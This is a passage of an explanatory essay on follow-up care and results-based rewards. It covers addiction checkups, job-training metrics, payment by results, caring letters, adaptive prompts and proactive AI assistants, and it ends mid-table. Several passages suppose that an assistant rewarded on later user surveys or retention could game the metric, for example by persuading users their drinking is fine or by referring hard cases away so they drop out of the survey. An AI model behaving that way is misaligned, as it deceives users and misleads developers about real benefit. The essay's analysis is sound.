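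The trial randomly assigned 349 patients to usual continuing care, with or without the app for eight months. Over the following year, patients with the app reported 49% fewer days of risky drinking. At eight months, 78% of them had not drunk in the previous 30 days, compared with 67% of the other group. Four months after the app period ended, the figures were 79% and 66%. *Online Intervention as Strategy to Reach Men* notes that patients reported their own drinking and that about 22% of each group had dropped out by then. The app group also received a smartphone with a data plan.

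Encouragingly, the difference persisted after patients no longer had the app. This may be partly because the app increased participation in outpatient treatment, which McKay reports accounted for some of its benefits. In a second trial, A-CHESS again reduced drinking compared with usual care, but combining it with telephone counselling worked no better than either alone.

A more self-contained system had less success. Patients phoned a computer every day and reported on 16 topics, including drinking, mood and craving. The computer gave tailored feedback when their answers suggested a risk, and a counsellor recorded a personal message once a month. Most of the main comparisons with usual care showed no difference in drinking.

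### What the more successful programmes did

Successful programmes shared several features. Staff contacted patients on a schedule instead of waiting for them to call. They measured the problem in a consistent way, such as with a symptom scale or a urine test, and changed the treatment if the results got worse or didn't improve. Patients who relapsed could return to treatment quickly, without having to find a clinic and start again.

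Scheduled contact does not seem to be enough. *Effectiveness of Telephone-Based Health Coaching for Patients with Chronic Conditions* compared coached and uncoached patients over two years, in separate programmes for chronic illness, heart failure and mental health. Coaching did not significantly change how soon patients returned to hospital in any programme. Coached heart failure patients had fewer admissions overall, but coached chronic illness patients had slightly higher odds of readmission.

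Two primary-care trials in McKay's review suggest what else a programme needs. One offered 563 people leaving detoxification a team with a nurse, a social worker, a general physician and a psychiatrist. After a year, 40% were abstaining from heavy drinking, opioids and stimulants, compared with 42% in usual care. The other gave 163 patients with alcohol dependence 26 weeks of care management that concentrated on medication. Of these, 66% received naltrexone, a drug that reduces drinking, compared with 12% of patients referred to a specialist clinic. The care-management patients had fewer days of heavy drinking, but no more of them abstained completely.

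Care managers in IMPACT also got many more patients into effective treatment, and the recovery checkups got people back into it. The Camden team referred patients to services that may have had little more to offer them. Follow-up appears to help mainly when it changes what treatment the patient gets and that treatment works. This is inferred from comparing programmes that differed in many ways. Only the four-year checkup trial isolated the effect of acting on a measurement.

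A message every Wednesday asking the worried user how she feels would supply the contact and perhaps the measurement. But if she replied that the worry was back and the assistant reassured her again, the message would have added another reassurance to her week. Changing the plan here would mean replacing reassurance with the probing questions and, if those failed too, helping her find a therapist.

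Studies have also repeatedly found that follow-up helps some people much more than others. McKay found larger benefits among patients who were still using drugs early in treatment, or who had little social support or weak motivation. For patients with a poor early response, even the expensive combination of calls and coupons saved money overall, while for the average patient it was worse value than ordinary treatment. A service that contacts everyone equally may spend most of its effort on people who would have recovered anyway, and may annoy some of them.

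### Consent, duty and someone who can act

These services followed up with patients who had agreed to it, which probably contributed to their results. In Camden, 633 of the 1,442 eligible patients did not join the trial, including 127 who refused and 427 who put off the decision. Someone who asks an AI assistant about her drinking has not enrolled in a programme that will contact her for two years.

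Some of the most intensive monitoring depends on pressure that no assistant should be able to apply. Programmes for doctors and pilots with addictions combine treatment with random drug tests for five years or more, and participants can lose their licences if they fail. A commercial version for other patients, My First Year of Recovery, sends test results to people such as a spouse or an employer. In an evaluation without a control group, 54% of its patients drank or used drugs during the year. The programme kept or re-engaged 71% of those who did, and half of that group then stayed abstinent for at least two months.

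Clinicians also have a diagnosis to work from, so they know what to measure and which treatments have worked for similar patients. Many of the problems people bring to assistants have no standard measure, and nobody has established what to try next when the first advice about a bad job fails. An assistant would usually have to rely on what the user chooses to tell it, with no urine test or medical record to check it against.

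Finally, clinicians have both a professional duty and the means to respond to what they find. When a patient in IMPACT did not improve, a psychiatrist could recommend a different drug. When a checkup revealed a relapse, the linkage manager could book a bed and arrange a ride there. Scheduled contact by software could cost far less than a nurse's phone call, but an assistant that learned of a relapse could offer only more conversation unless it had an arrangement with a person or a clinic.

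## What happens when services are paid or rated by results?

Rewarding addiction patients for attending phone sessions did not reduce their drug use. Governments and universities can similarly reward service providers for a quick measure, such as how many trainees find jobs or how students rate a course, or they can wait to see whether the benefit lasts. Public services have tried both, and their results suggest what might happen if developers changed the rewards they use to train assistants.

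### Job placements and later earnings

The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) programme was once the largest federal training scheme in the United States. More than 600 local centres offered disadvantaged people classes, subsidised work or help with finding a job. States rewarded the centres largely for how many trainees had jobs, and at what wage, when they left the programme or 13 weeks later. A successful centre could increase its budget by as much as 20–30%.

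These measures were cheap to collect, but they did not measure what the training had added. If $Y^1_i$ is what person $i$ earns after training and $Y^0_i$ is what she would have earned without it, the benefit to her is

$$\Delta_i = Y^1_i - Y^0_i$$

The states rewarded good average job outcomes soon after training. A trainee who would have found the same job anyway therefore counted as a success, even though the training had made no difference to her outcome. If the training encouraged her to go to college instead, she counted as a failure, although she might earn more for decades.

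*The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) tested the quick measures against an experiment at 16 of the centres. The experimenters had randomly chosen which accepted applicants could enter the programme and which had to go without it for 18 months. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without training, so Heckman and colleagues sorted the men and the women into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, education and training centre. They estimated how much each group had gained after 18 and 30 months, then checked whether the groups that did well on the quick measures had also gained the most.

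The quick measures mostly did not predict later gains in earnings or employment. Of 32 relationships between a quick measure and a later gain, 20 were negative. Only one was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and it was negative too. Groups of women with higher wages on leaving the programme had gained less employment. No measure explained more than about 12% of the variation in gains. Measuring wages and earnings 13 weeks after the programme instead of at the end usually made the predictions worse.

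The estimated gains were imprecise, which would make even a good measure look weaker than it was. But Heckman and colleagues found similar results in most of five other studies. The most favourable of these looked at a programme that trained welfare recipients as home health aides, where trainees' jobs and wages soon after the programme did predict how much they had gained. Heckman and colleagues suggest this was because the programme prepared similar people for one occupation and did not lead them into further study.

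The same difficulty would arise when a user asks an assistant about a bad job. If the developer checked after three months whether users had found new work, advice to take the first offer would score well and advice to retrain would score badly. The check would be more reliable for a narrower task, such as applying for a particular licence.

### Student ratings and later courses

Users already rate AI assistants, as students rate university teachers. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) compared students' ratings of their instructors with the students' later achievement at the US Air Force Academy. The academy had randomly assigned the 10,534 students in the data to instructors in required courses. Everyone taking introductory calculus followed the same syllabus and sat the same exams, and instructors marked the exams jointly, so a lenient instructor could not raise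 a class's grades. The students then had to take more advanced courses in mathematics, science and engineering.

An instructor 1 SD better than average at raising calculus grades raised them by about 0.05 SD. Instructors' effects on grades in later courses varied by about the same amount. In Carrell and West's rankings, instructors who ranked high for their effect on calculus grades tended to rank low for their effect on later grades (correlation −0.68). Student ratings were positively correlated with the effect on calculus grades (0.36) and negatively correlated with the effect on later grades (−0.31). The instructor who ranked last for later grades ranked sixth in student ratings and seventh for calculus grades.

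The −0.68 figure probably exaggerates the conflict. Carrell and West's estimated variances and covariance imply a correlation of only about −0.15, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence on ratings is somewhat firmer. On each of the six rating questions they present, higher scores went with worse later grades, and three of these relationships were significant at the 5% level. At the least, neither ratings nor first-course grades identified the instructors whose students would do best later.

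Students of less experienced instructors tended to do better in calculus, while students of more experienced instructors tended to do better in later courses. Carrell and West can only speculate about the reason. All the instructors saw the exam in advance, so the less experienced ones may have taught more closely to it, while the others may have spent time on ideas that helped only later.

That would be an example of a rewarded proxy becoming a worse measure of the benefit it stands for. At first the proxy is a reasonable guide, since students who understand calculus usually do better in the exam. Once a reward depends on it, people look for easier ways to raise it, such as rehearsing likely questions. This leaves less time for slower work, so the proxy can rise while the benefit shrinks. Neither study measured how much the rewards had caused this, but both found proxies weak enough for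 it to happen.

Surveying users later would not necessarily prevent the same drift. Suppose a developer rewards an assistant when users who asked about their drinking report a month later that they feel in control. The assistant could earn the reward by helping them drink less, which is slow and often fails, or by convincing them that they do not drink too much, which might take one conversation.

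### Paying for recovery in England

To reward more lasting results, eight areas of England began in April 2012 to pay providers of drug and alcohol treatment partly according to whether patients recovered. The results that earned payment included becoming abstinent, leaving treatment free of drugs of dependence and not returning within 12 months. Between 10% and 100% of a provider's contract depended on these results.

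Evaluators compared the change in these areas with the change in the rest of England over the same period. *The impact of paying treatment providers for outcomes* (2015) reports that in the first year, drug patients in the pilot areas became 1.3 percentage points less likely to complete treatment and 0.9 points more likely to decline to continue it, relative to patients in the 141 other areas.

*Does paying service providers by results improve recovery outcomes for drug misusers* (Jones, Pierce and colleagues, 2018) extended the comparison to two years before and two years after the scheme began, covering about 300,000 courses of drug treatment. The table shows the change in the odds of each result in the pilot areas relative to the change elsewhere. A number below 1 means the pilot areas did worse.

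| Result for drug patients | Relative odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completed treatment | 0.60 | 0.53–0.67 |
| Completed treatment and did not return | 0.63 | 0.52–0.77 |
| Abstinent during treatment | 1.50 | 1.30–1.72 |
| Not injecting during treatment | 1.32 | 1.10–1.59 |

If 30% of patients would otherwise have completed treatment, relative odds of 0.60 mean about 20% did. Jones and colleagues found no significant change in deaths, recorded crime or housing. The improvements during treatment are encouraging, but they apply only to patients who stayed long enough for a review.

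So the pilot areas did worse on one of the main results they were paying for. *Evaluation of the Drugs and Alcohol Recovery Payment by Results Pilot Programme*, by Donmall, Sutton and colleagues, looked for reasons in treatment records and interviews with 356 people, including officials, staff and patients. One reason was the safeguard against providers choosing easy patients. In most pilot areas, separate assessors had to see each patient first and set the payment according to how difficult the case was. Staff complained that this delayed treatment. The share of drug patients who waited more than three weeks rose from 4% to 7% in the pilot areas, while it fell from 7% to 6% elsewhere. Alcohol patients in the pilot areas waited less than before, although they too became less likely to complete treatment.

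Another possible reason is that a provider lost money if a patient came back within a year, which may have made staff reluctant to discharge anyone they were unsure about. In line with this, fewer drug patients completed treatment, but those who did were less likely to return. However, Donmall and colleagues did not find that more patients remained in treatment after a year, as would be expected if providers had simply kept them longer. The scheme also brought a lot of paperwork. Average costs rose by 13–14% more for drug patients in the pilot areas than elsewhere.

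Local results were too noisy to show reliably which providers were doing well. Suppose a clinic treats 200 patients a year and each has a 30% chance of completing treatment. In 19 years out of 20, the share who complete it will be between about 24% and 36%, with the variation due only to luck. If all the clinic's income depended on completions, it could lose a fifth of that income in a bad year without doing anything worse.

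These results do not prove that paying for recovery must fail. The government had not chosen the areas at random, managers had little time to prepare, and cuts to public spending were affecting other services. Some managers also said providers could lose money for poor results but not earn extra for good ones.

A more basic problem was the definition of recovery. One patient told the evaluators of being stable on prescribed medication for more than ten years before the clinic cut the dose. The patient's worker said the cut was "down to money". A single account cannot show how often this happened, but the incentive is clear, because a patient who stays well on medication never completes treatment. Rewarding an assistant when users stop raising a problem would create the same incentive to cut off help that works only while it continues.

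### Avoiding the hard cases

Providers can also improve their results by changing whom they treat. For example, a hypothetical clinic has room for 100 patients and receives a payment for each one who recovers.

| | Mild problems | Severe problems |
|---|---|---|
| Recover without treatment | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Recover with treatment | 85 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Recoveries that earn a payment | 85 | 30 |
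| Recoveries that treatment caused | 5 | 20 |

The clinic earns almost three times as much if it fills its places with mild cases, even though treating severe cases would do four times as much good. The example already measures the lasting result, so waiting longer or measuring recovery more accurately would not remove the incentive to choose mild cases. Economists call this practice cream skimming.

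In the early 1990s, Maine began linking addiction clinics' funding to their performance. *Selection Incentives in a Performance-Based Contracting System* (Shen, 2003) examined outpatient programmes there between 1991 and 1995. The contracts covered patients funded by the state's Office of Substance Abuse. Shen compared them with patients in the same programmes who were funded by Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. After the change, the share of state-funded patients with the most severe problems fell by 7%, while the share among Medicaid patients rose by 2%. Shen concluded that the clinics were selecting easier patients to improve their results.

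Lu, Ma and Yuan (2003), in *Risk selection and matching in performance-based contracting*, interpreted data from the same state more favourably. They found that the contracts led clinics to refer more patients elsewhere and improved the match between the severity of patients' problems and the intensity of their treatment, with no significant increase in "dumping" (getting rid of costly patients). Shen counted only outpatients, so a severely ill patient whom a clinic had turned away would look the same in those figures as one it had sent to a more suitable residential programme. An evaluator would have to find out what happened to the patients who left to tell these cases apart.

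Evidence from other services is also mixed. Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied employment programmes that moved from partly to wholly results-based pay. Providers selected easier clients, and the most employable clients found more jobs, but the jobs did not last longer. *Drug treatment service procurement*, a systematic review, reports that some financial incentives for drug treatment did not lead providers to select easier clients. At the JTPA centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, caseworkers favoured the applicants with the poorest prospects, apparently because they wanted to help the neediest, even though this made their results look worse.

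An assistant's replies affect who keeps writing to it, even though it cannot choose who starts. Suppose a developer surveys everyone who has discussed a problem in at least three conversations, and rewards the assistant for the share who are better three months later. If the assistant refers people with long-standing drinking problems to a helpline in their first conversation, those who don't return will be left out of the survey, and the share who are better will rise. Training could reinforce this habit without anyone intending it. Some of those referrals would be right, but to judge them the developer would need to know, as in Maine, whether users had reached the service and been helped there. Surveying everyone who raised the problem, including those who left after one conversation, would remove much of the advantage of sending them away.

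Funders have tried other safeguards. According to Barnow's *The Role of Performance Management in Workforce Investment Programs*, JTPA required at least 65% of a centre's participants to be people it classed as "hard to serve". England's higher payments for difficult cases served the same purpose more flexibly, but they depended on an accurate first assessment. Staff there found that patients often disclosed their most serious problems only once they trusted someone, when it was usually too late to change the payment. An assistant that judged the difficulty of a problem from a user's first message would likewise miss what the user disclosed later.

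### A scheme that rewarded attendance

Delaware had more success by paying for less ambitious results. From 2002 it paid outpatient addiction programmes for filling their places, for patients' active participation and for completed treatment. According to *Association of Alternative Payment and Delivery Models With Outcomes for Mental Health*, a systematic review, waits became shorter, patients stayed longer and more of them met the targets for participation. The programmes appeared to be treating increasingly sick patients over the same period, so they probably did not achieve this by choosing easier cases.

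The scheme probably worked because clinic staff have much more influence over whether a patient attends this month than over whether she is abstinent next year. They also find out quickly whether their efforts are working, and a clinic paid to fill its places has less reason to turn anyone away. Similarly, according to a commentary from the Society for the Study of Addiction, there is good evidence for paying for specific steps, such as testing patients for blood-borne viruses, but it is doubtful that the approach works for a whole treatment system.

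Paying providers for a step in treatment helps patients only if that step is good for them. In 2008 Delaware began rewarding its detoxification provider for getting frequent patients into further treatment. More of these patients entered it, but only 8% of the resulting courses of treatment lasted as long as the state intended. *Performance measures for substance use disorders* records that the state later dropped its scheme for outpatient programmes.

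The equivalent for an assistant would be to reward behavior within the conversation that trials have shown to help users later. Teaching already has candidates, such as having students attempt a problem before they see the answer, but there are none yet for most personal problems.

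## When and how should an assistant follow up?

A developer who rewards an assistant for asking a good question during a conversation still doesn't know what happened afterwards. The assistant has to raise the matter again to find out, but most users, unlike patients in continuing care, have not agreed to any follow-up.

An assistant can look beyond the immediate request in four ways. When the worried user describes this Sunday's headache, it can ask how often the worry comes back. When she returns the following Sunday, it can ask whether last week's plan helped. It can also message her on Wednesday evening if she agreed to a check-in then, or message her without asking her permission first.

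| Practice | Memory it needs | Timing | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about the wider problem during the conversation | The current conversation | Once the assistant has dealt with the request | None, but the user can decline to answer |
| Resuming the matter when the user returns | The problem and the last plan | The user's next visit | Consent to storing earlier conversations |
| A check-in the user agreed to | The problem, the plan, the agreed question and an end date | A time the user chose | Consent to messages about this matter on this channel |
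| An unsolicited message | Enough to guess whether the user would welcome it | A time the system picks | Often only a general setting that allows notifications |

Asking a question during the conversation requires no stored data and doesn't interrupt the user, though it can still be a nuisance. An assistant has no reason to ask how much someone drinks if he wants a wine to go with fish, but it probably has one if he asks how to hide a hangover from his boss.

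Following up depends on what the assistant remembers. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, but does not retain every detail. It might remember that a user worries about headaches but forget that she planned to wait until morning before asking again.

Memory also raises a privacy problem. Caswell points out in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* that ChatGPT infers part of a user's profile and may show her an incomplete summary of it. She can correct a mistake she sees, but she may never discover that the system has inferred that she drinks heavily because she once asked about hangovers. If the assistant begins by stating what it remembers about her problem, she can correct it or ask it to drop the subject.

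An assistant that follows up only when a user returns can't reach people who stay away. A man who meant to stop drinking and then relapsed may be too embarrassed to return, so the assistant would have to contact him.

### Letters after a suicidal crisis

Suicide prevention has the longest record of sending brief messages to people who have turned down other help. In a trial published in 2001, the psychiatrist Jerome Motto and his colleague Alan Bostrom studied more than 800 people who had been in hospital for depression or suicide risk and had refused further treatment. They randomly assigned some to receive short letters expressing concern and the others to receive none. *One Size Does Not Fit All* reports that the letters continued for five years. *Brief interventions in suicide prevention across the continuum of care* reports that significantly fewer of the people who received letters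 died by suicide in the first two years.

Later trials of these "caring contacts" have had mixed results. The same editorial describes a meta-analysis that identified five more studies and found no overall reduction in suicide. At two years, two studies showed a lower risk and one showed a higher risk. The editorial suggests that if the letters do prevent suicides, they probably work best for people like Motto and Bostrom's patients, who had recently been in hospital and had refused treatment.

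Suicide attempts are more common than deaths, so an effect on them is easier to detect. *Piloting an ecological momentary assessment block design* describes fewer attempts as the most consistent benefit of caring contacts, although researchers do not know how the messages produce it. *Mechanisms of brief contact interventions in clinical populations* lists trials with mixed results. In Iran, postcards to 2,300 people reduced attempts over a year, but phone calls to 632 people in another trial did not. A much smaller British trial of letters, calls and an information leaflet recorded more self-harm among the people who received them. The contact may have made these patients more willing to go to hospital after harming themselves, which would explain some of the increase.

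In a trial with suicidal US military personnel, researchers sent the messages by text, which is closer to what an assistant would do. According to *One Size Does Not Fit All*, recipients made fewer suicide attempts over 12 months and were less likely to report any suicidal thoughts, though the texts did not help on every measure.

The largest evaluation is *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans* (Reger, Legler and colleagues, 2024). The US Department of Veterans Affairs posted nine cards over a year to veterans who had contacted its crisis line. The cards carried good wishes and a number to call with questions or to opt out. Over 12 months, 7.7% of recipients attempted suicide, compared with 7.8% of callers who received no cards. Many of the callers in the second group had called before the programme began.

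After statistical adjustment, recipients' rate of first outpatient mental health visits was 19% higher than the comparison group's. But before adjustment, a smaller share of recipients had such a visit (71%, compared with 75%), so the apparent benefit depends on how well the adjustment accounted for differences between the groups, including the effects of the pandemic. The researchers randomised only whether a clinician or a fellow veteran signed the cards, which made no difference.

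Only 70 of about 94,000 veterans opted out of receiving nine cards a year, although others may have thrown the cards away unread. But a phone notification interrupts people more than a card does, and an assistant could send far more than nine a year.

These results justify only modest expectations. A kind message takes little effort and may help some people who have refused all other help, but it does not reliably prevent a crisis. The messages in these trials came from hospitals, clinicians or fellow veterans, so recipients might respond differently to software that expresses concern.

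### Prompts at the right moment

The veterans' cards went out on fixed dates, but a phone app can time its messages to suit the user's situation. *reBandit* (2024) describes "just-in-time adaptive interventions", which use rapidly changing information about a person's state and surroundings to decide whether and how to step in. For example, an app that encourages walking could send a suggestion when its user has been sitting for an hour and send nothing when she is already walking.

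Researchers test such prompts with micro-randomised trials. An ordinary trial randomly assigns each person once, for instance to have an app or go without it. A micro-randomised trial randomises each possible prompt, so the same person may receive one at noon on Tuesday and none at noon on Wednesday. If the chance of a prompt stays constant, its average effect at decision point $t$ is

$$\beta(t)=\mathbb{E}[Y_t\mid A_t=1,\,I_t=1]-\mathbb{E}[Y_t\mid A_t=0,\,I_t=1]$$

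Here $A_t$ is 1 if the app sends the prompt and 0 if not, $I_t=1$ means the person is available to receive one, and $Y_t$ is an outcome measured soon afterwards, such as the person's step count. Because the trial keeps randomising, researchers can see whether $\beta(t)$ shrinks over the weeks.

*Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes the first trial of HeartSteps, an app that suggests short walks. In the trial, 37 adults used the app for 42 days. Up to five times a day, at times the participants had chosen, the app decided at random whether to send a suggestion. It sent nothing if they were unavailable. This design allowed up to 7,770 randomised decisions.

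*Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity* reports that step counts were 24% higher with a suggestion than without one, but the effect did not last through the six-week study. In another six-week study, motivational texts to students also raised daily steps at first, then lost some of their effect. A developer who tested either system for only a week would have overestimated its value. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes a successor to the HeartSteps trial that randomises prompts for a year.

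Even a year-long trial of this kind mainly measures each prompt's effect soon after it arrives. Everyone in HeartSteps had the app, so the comparison cannot show whether the app made participants fitter. A walk after a prompt may also replace one the person would have taken that evening.

Prompts may become less effective as people get used to them or tire of the interruptions. The designers of Oralytics, an app that encourages tooth brushing, tried to allow for this. Twice a day, an algorithm decides whether to send a prompt, and a sensor in the toothbrush records the person's brushing. The algorithm is a contextual bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning that chooses the action with the highest expected immediate reward in the person's current situation. On its own, it would not account for the possibility that today's prompt makes next week's less effective.

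Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, therefore subtracted a cost for sending too many messages:

$$R_t=Q_t-C_t$$

$$C_t=\begin{cases}\xi_1\,\mathbf{1}[\bar B_t>b]\,\mathbf{1}[\bar A_t>a_1]+\xi_2\,\mathbf{1}[\bar A_t>a_2] & \text{if } A_t=1\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } A_t=0\end{cases}$$

$Q_t$ is the quality of the brushing, measured as the seconds spent brushing minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, capped at 180. $\bar B_t$ is the person's average quality over the past week, and $\bar A_t$ is roughly the share of recent occasions on which she received a prompt, with more weight on the latest ones. Each $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The team set $b$ at 111 seconds, $a_1$ at 0.5 and $a_2$ at 0.8. A prompt to someone who already brushes well therefore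 incurs the penalty $\xi_1$ once she has been getting prompts about half the time. A prompt to anyone who has been getting them more than about 80% of the time incurs the penalty $\xi_2$.

Suppose that $\xi_1$ is 20 and that a prompt would add 12 seconds of good brushing. For someone who averages 120 seconds and has received prompts on 60% of recent occasions, another prompt changes the reward by $12-20=-8$, so the algorithm will tend not to send one. For someone who averages 80 seconds and has been prompted just as often, nothing is subtracted and the reward rises by 12. The first person gets fewer messages because Trella and colleagues believed that people who already brush well would get annoyed by them sooner.

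The penalty for prompting is a rough substitute for estimating how much each prompt changes later rewards. A fuller algorithm would make that estimate, but Trella and colleagues expected too little data to do so reliably. They chose the thresholds from expert judgement and tuned $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ in simulations. Those simulations used brushing records from 13 people who had never received a prompt, so the records contained no direct evidence of how quickly people tire of prompts. The team still judged the algorithm by total brushing quality, without subtracting the penalty, because avoiding annoyance was a means to better brushing.

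*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the first full deployment, with 79 patients from Los Angeles dental clinics who took part for 70 days each. The app timed prompts by when patients said they usually brushed, but even a well-written reminder is of little use to someone who has already brushed. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) compares ways of predicting when people will actually brush, one of which is now used in an ongoing clinical trial.

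Cannabis use is closer to the personal problems that people bring to assistants. *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Ghosh, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes MiWaves, an app for people aged 18 to 25 who want help cutting down. Twice a day, its algorithm decides whether to send a message with a strategy, such as an activity that does not involve cannabis.

 

Participants in *It felt more real* (2025) were generally content with the timing and frequency of the messages. They found it useful to record their cannabis use and see the trend, but messages with prompts to type a response or explore a link felt like a burden.

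MiWaves had a weaker measure of success than Oralytics. According to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024), its algorithm learned from how much people engaged with the app and its suggestions, not from whether they used less cannabis. A person can read every message and still smoke as much as before. Everyone in the trial received the app, so the trial had no comparison group to show whether it reduced use.

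### What assistants do now

Developers of general assistants have begun to have them message users first, though not always for the user's sake. In July 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was training chatbots to do this. According to The Decoder, a bot could write only to someone who had sent it at least five messages within 14 days, and could send only one follow-up. Meta confirmed the test. TechCentral.ie gives the example of a bot called "The Maestro of Movie Magic" asking whether the user has found any new favourite soundtracks.

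These limits reduce the nuisance, but someone who has sent a bot five messages may still not want to hear from it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025), the project aimed to increase re-engagement and retention. Its success would therefore depend on whether people came back, and a company limited to one message could still design that message to keep them from leaving.

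OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pulse in September 2025 and presented it as a way to help users make progress. Each night, Pulse researched topics from the user's chats and saved memories, and in the morning it showed a short set of updates. These could include next steps towards a long-term goal, such as training for a triathlon. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) said that Pulse was not meant "to keep you scrolling", and most updates disappeared after a day. OpenAI also warned that Pulse might offer tips for a project the user had already finished. An assistant could prevent this mistake by asking the user one question about their progress.

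Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) cautioned that not everyone would want a chatbot that starts conversations or uses its memory of past ones. OpenAI has since decided to retire Pulse, its proactive ChatGPT feature. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* says the company learned that proactive features are most useful when users can steer them, and directs people to scheduled tasks instead.

Scheduled tasks are the closest ChatGPT comes to an agreed check-in. The user says what ChatGPT should do and when, and can edit, pause or delete the task. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* says that free users can have three active tasks, each running up to once a day, and that inactive tasks may pause automatically. Users normally start these tasks themselves, but connecting a financial account may create a weekly finances update that the user never requested and then has to turn off.

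The personal agents of 2026 can also act between conversations. Meta launched Muse in the United States in September, for adults only. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reports that Muse can turn a goal such as a year of exercise into a plan and then advance the plan on its own. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, reports that Meta promised to keep conversations with Muse away from advertising. That addresses one privacy concern, but an agent that works on someone's goals for a year will still accumulate a detailed record of them.

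OpenAI launched its own agents, called dots, the same month. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) say that since late October a dot can also text some users "proactively with updates that may be relevant for you". In December the company opened dots to a cheaper subscription tier, and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says they "find ways to help before you ask". The examples are mostly errands, such as noticing that an internet bill has gone up or that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper. A dot can check these things in an email account or on a shop's website, but it has to ask someone whether he drank less this week.

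### A check-in plan for cutting down on drinking

Suppose a man tells an assistant that he has about 25 drinks a week and wants to cut down to 14. The plan below is an illustration, and no trial has tested it as a whole. It uses regular measurement and quick return to treatment, the features that made addiction services' checkups useful.

Before agreeing on a target, the assistant should ask whether the user has ever had shaking, sweating or a seizure when he stopped drinking. People who depend on alcohol can become dangerously ill if they stop suddenly, so anyone who has had these symptoms needs medical advice first. If he has had none, they can agree on a weekly target that falls to 14 over the first month.

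The assistant then offers to check in with one message every Monday at 7 p.m. for 12 weeks, and explains what it will store and how he can stop the messages. He has to say yes to this specific offer. Turning on memory or allowing notifications for some other purpose does not count as agreement to messages about alcohol. If he says no, the assistant can still ask how things are going when he next brings up the subject.

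A notification can reveal the problem to anyone who sees his phone, so it should read only "Your Monday check-in is ready." ChatGPT users can currently hide a conversation behind a PIN, but OpenAI does not support scheduled tasks in locked chats, so he would have to choose between hiding the conversation and having the check-in there.

Each Monday the assistant asks the user how many drinks he had on each of the past seven days. Reporting seven numbers takes less effort than writing an account, and the numbers can be compared with those from earlier weeks. He and the assistant agree in advance on what each answer will lead to.

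| What he reports | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| A total within the target | Acknowledges it briefly and confirms the next date |
| A total above the target for one week | Asks which day was hardest and helps him change one thing |
| A total above the target for two weeks running | Suggests a doctor or alcohol service and offers to help arrange it |
| Shaking, confusion or a seizure after cutting down, or thoughts of suicide | Tells him at once to get urgent help and how to reach it |
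| Nothing | Sends one reminder, then waits for him to write |

When a user is cutting down on drinking, an assistant can avoid many false alarms by waiting for two bad weeks in a row before suggesting a doctor. Suppose the user now averages 10 drinks a week, a bad week means more than 14, and the weekly totals are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3. About 9% of weeks will be bad by chance. Over eight weeks, the probability of at least one bad week is 53%, but the probability of two in a row is only 5%. Because waiting may let a real relapse go on for another week before the assistant suggests more help, dangerous symptoms should trigger an immediate response.

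An assistant cannot prescribe medicine or supervise withdrawal, so the plan needs people who can. With the user's permission, it can find a local service, draft an appointment request and put the date in his calendar. At the next check-in it should ask whether he went, because finding a service does not help him unless he uses it. If he wants the assistant to tell his sister about a relapse, he should decide beforehand what it may say and when, and she should agree to receive the message.

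Regular messages could also give him false reassurance. He may feel that someone is watching over him, so the assistant has to say at the start that no person reads his answers and that it will not notice an emergency unless he reports one. It also should not tell him that his drinking is now safe because his totals have fallen, since people often undercount their drinks. If a technical failure stops a message, he could take the silence as a sign that all is well. Oralytics reduced a similar risk by preparing a schedule of prompts weeks ahead, so that a phone that missed an update could use the previous schedule. Entries in his own calendar would provide a similar backup for the drinking plan.

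The check-ins end after 12 weeks, or as soon as he asks to stop. They also end if he doesn't reply two Mondays in a row, whatever the reason. In the last message, the assistant tells him how his drinking has changed since the first week and asks whether he wants to continue, and it stops if he doesn't answer.

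## When does bringing users back become manipulation?

The check-in plan for the man who wants to drink less eventually stops asking him to come back. A company that judged the plan by retention would see that he returned every Monday for 12 weeks and then stopped, but not whether he had reached his target or given up on the assistant.

Repeat use is just as hard to interpret, because people come back for different reasons and retention metrics count every returning user as a success. A runner may open an assistant every week because its training advice works. Someone else may open it every night, wish she hadn't, and do it again the next night. The worried user returns on Sundays because she starts worrying again.

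### The case for counting return visits

Companies have a reasonable argument for tracking retention anyway, which is that people's choices are evidence of what they want. Economists call this "revealed preference". *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) makes the argument for Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. It assumes that people who find a chatbot's replies captivating will talk to it for longer and come back more often. OpenAI gives a similar reason for tracking how often people return to ChatGPT. A return visit also takes time, so it may be better evidence of value than a thumbs-up.

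Chai put the argument into practice in live experiments. For each reply, its chatbot generated four candidates and a reward model picked the one to send. Chai trained the reward model on users' behaviour instead of labellers' judgements. One version predicted whether the user would keep talking, another whether the user would accept the reply rather than press a button for a different one, and a third whether the user would do both. Chai gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared the results with those of the same chatbot without a reward model.

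| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
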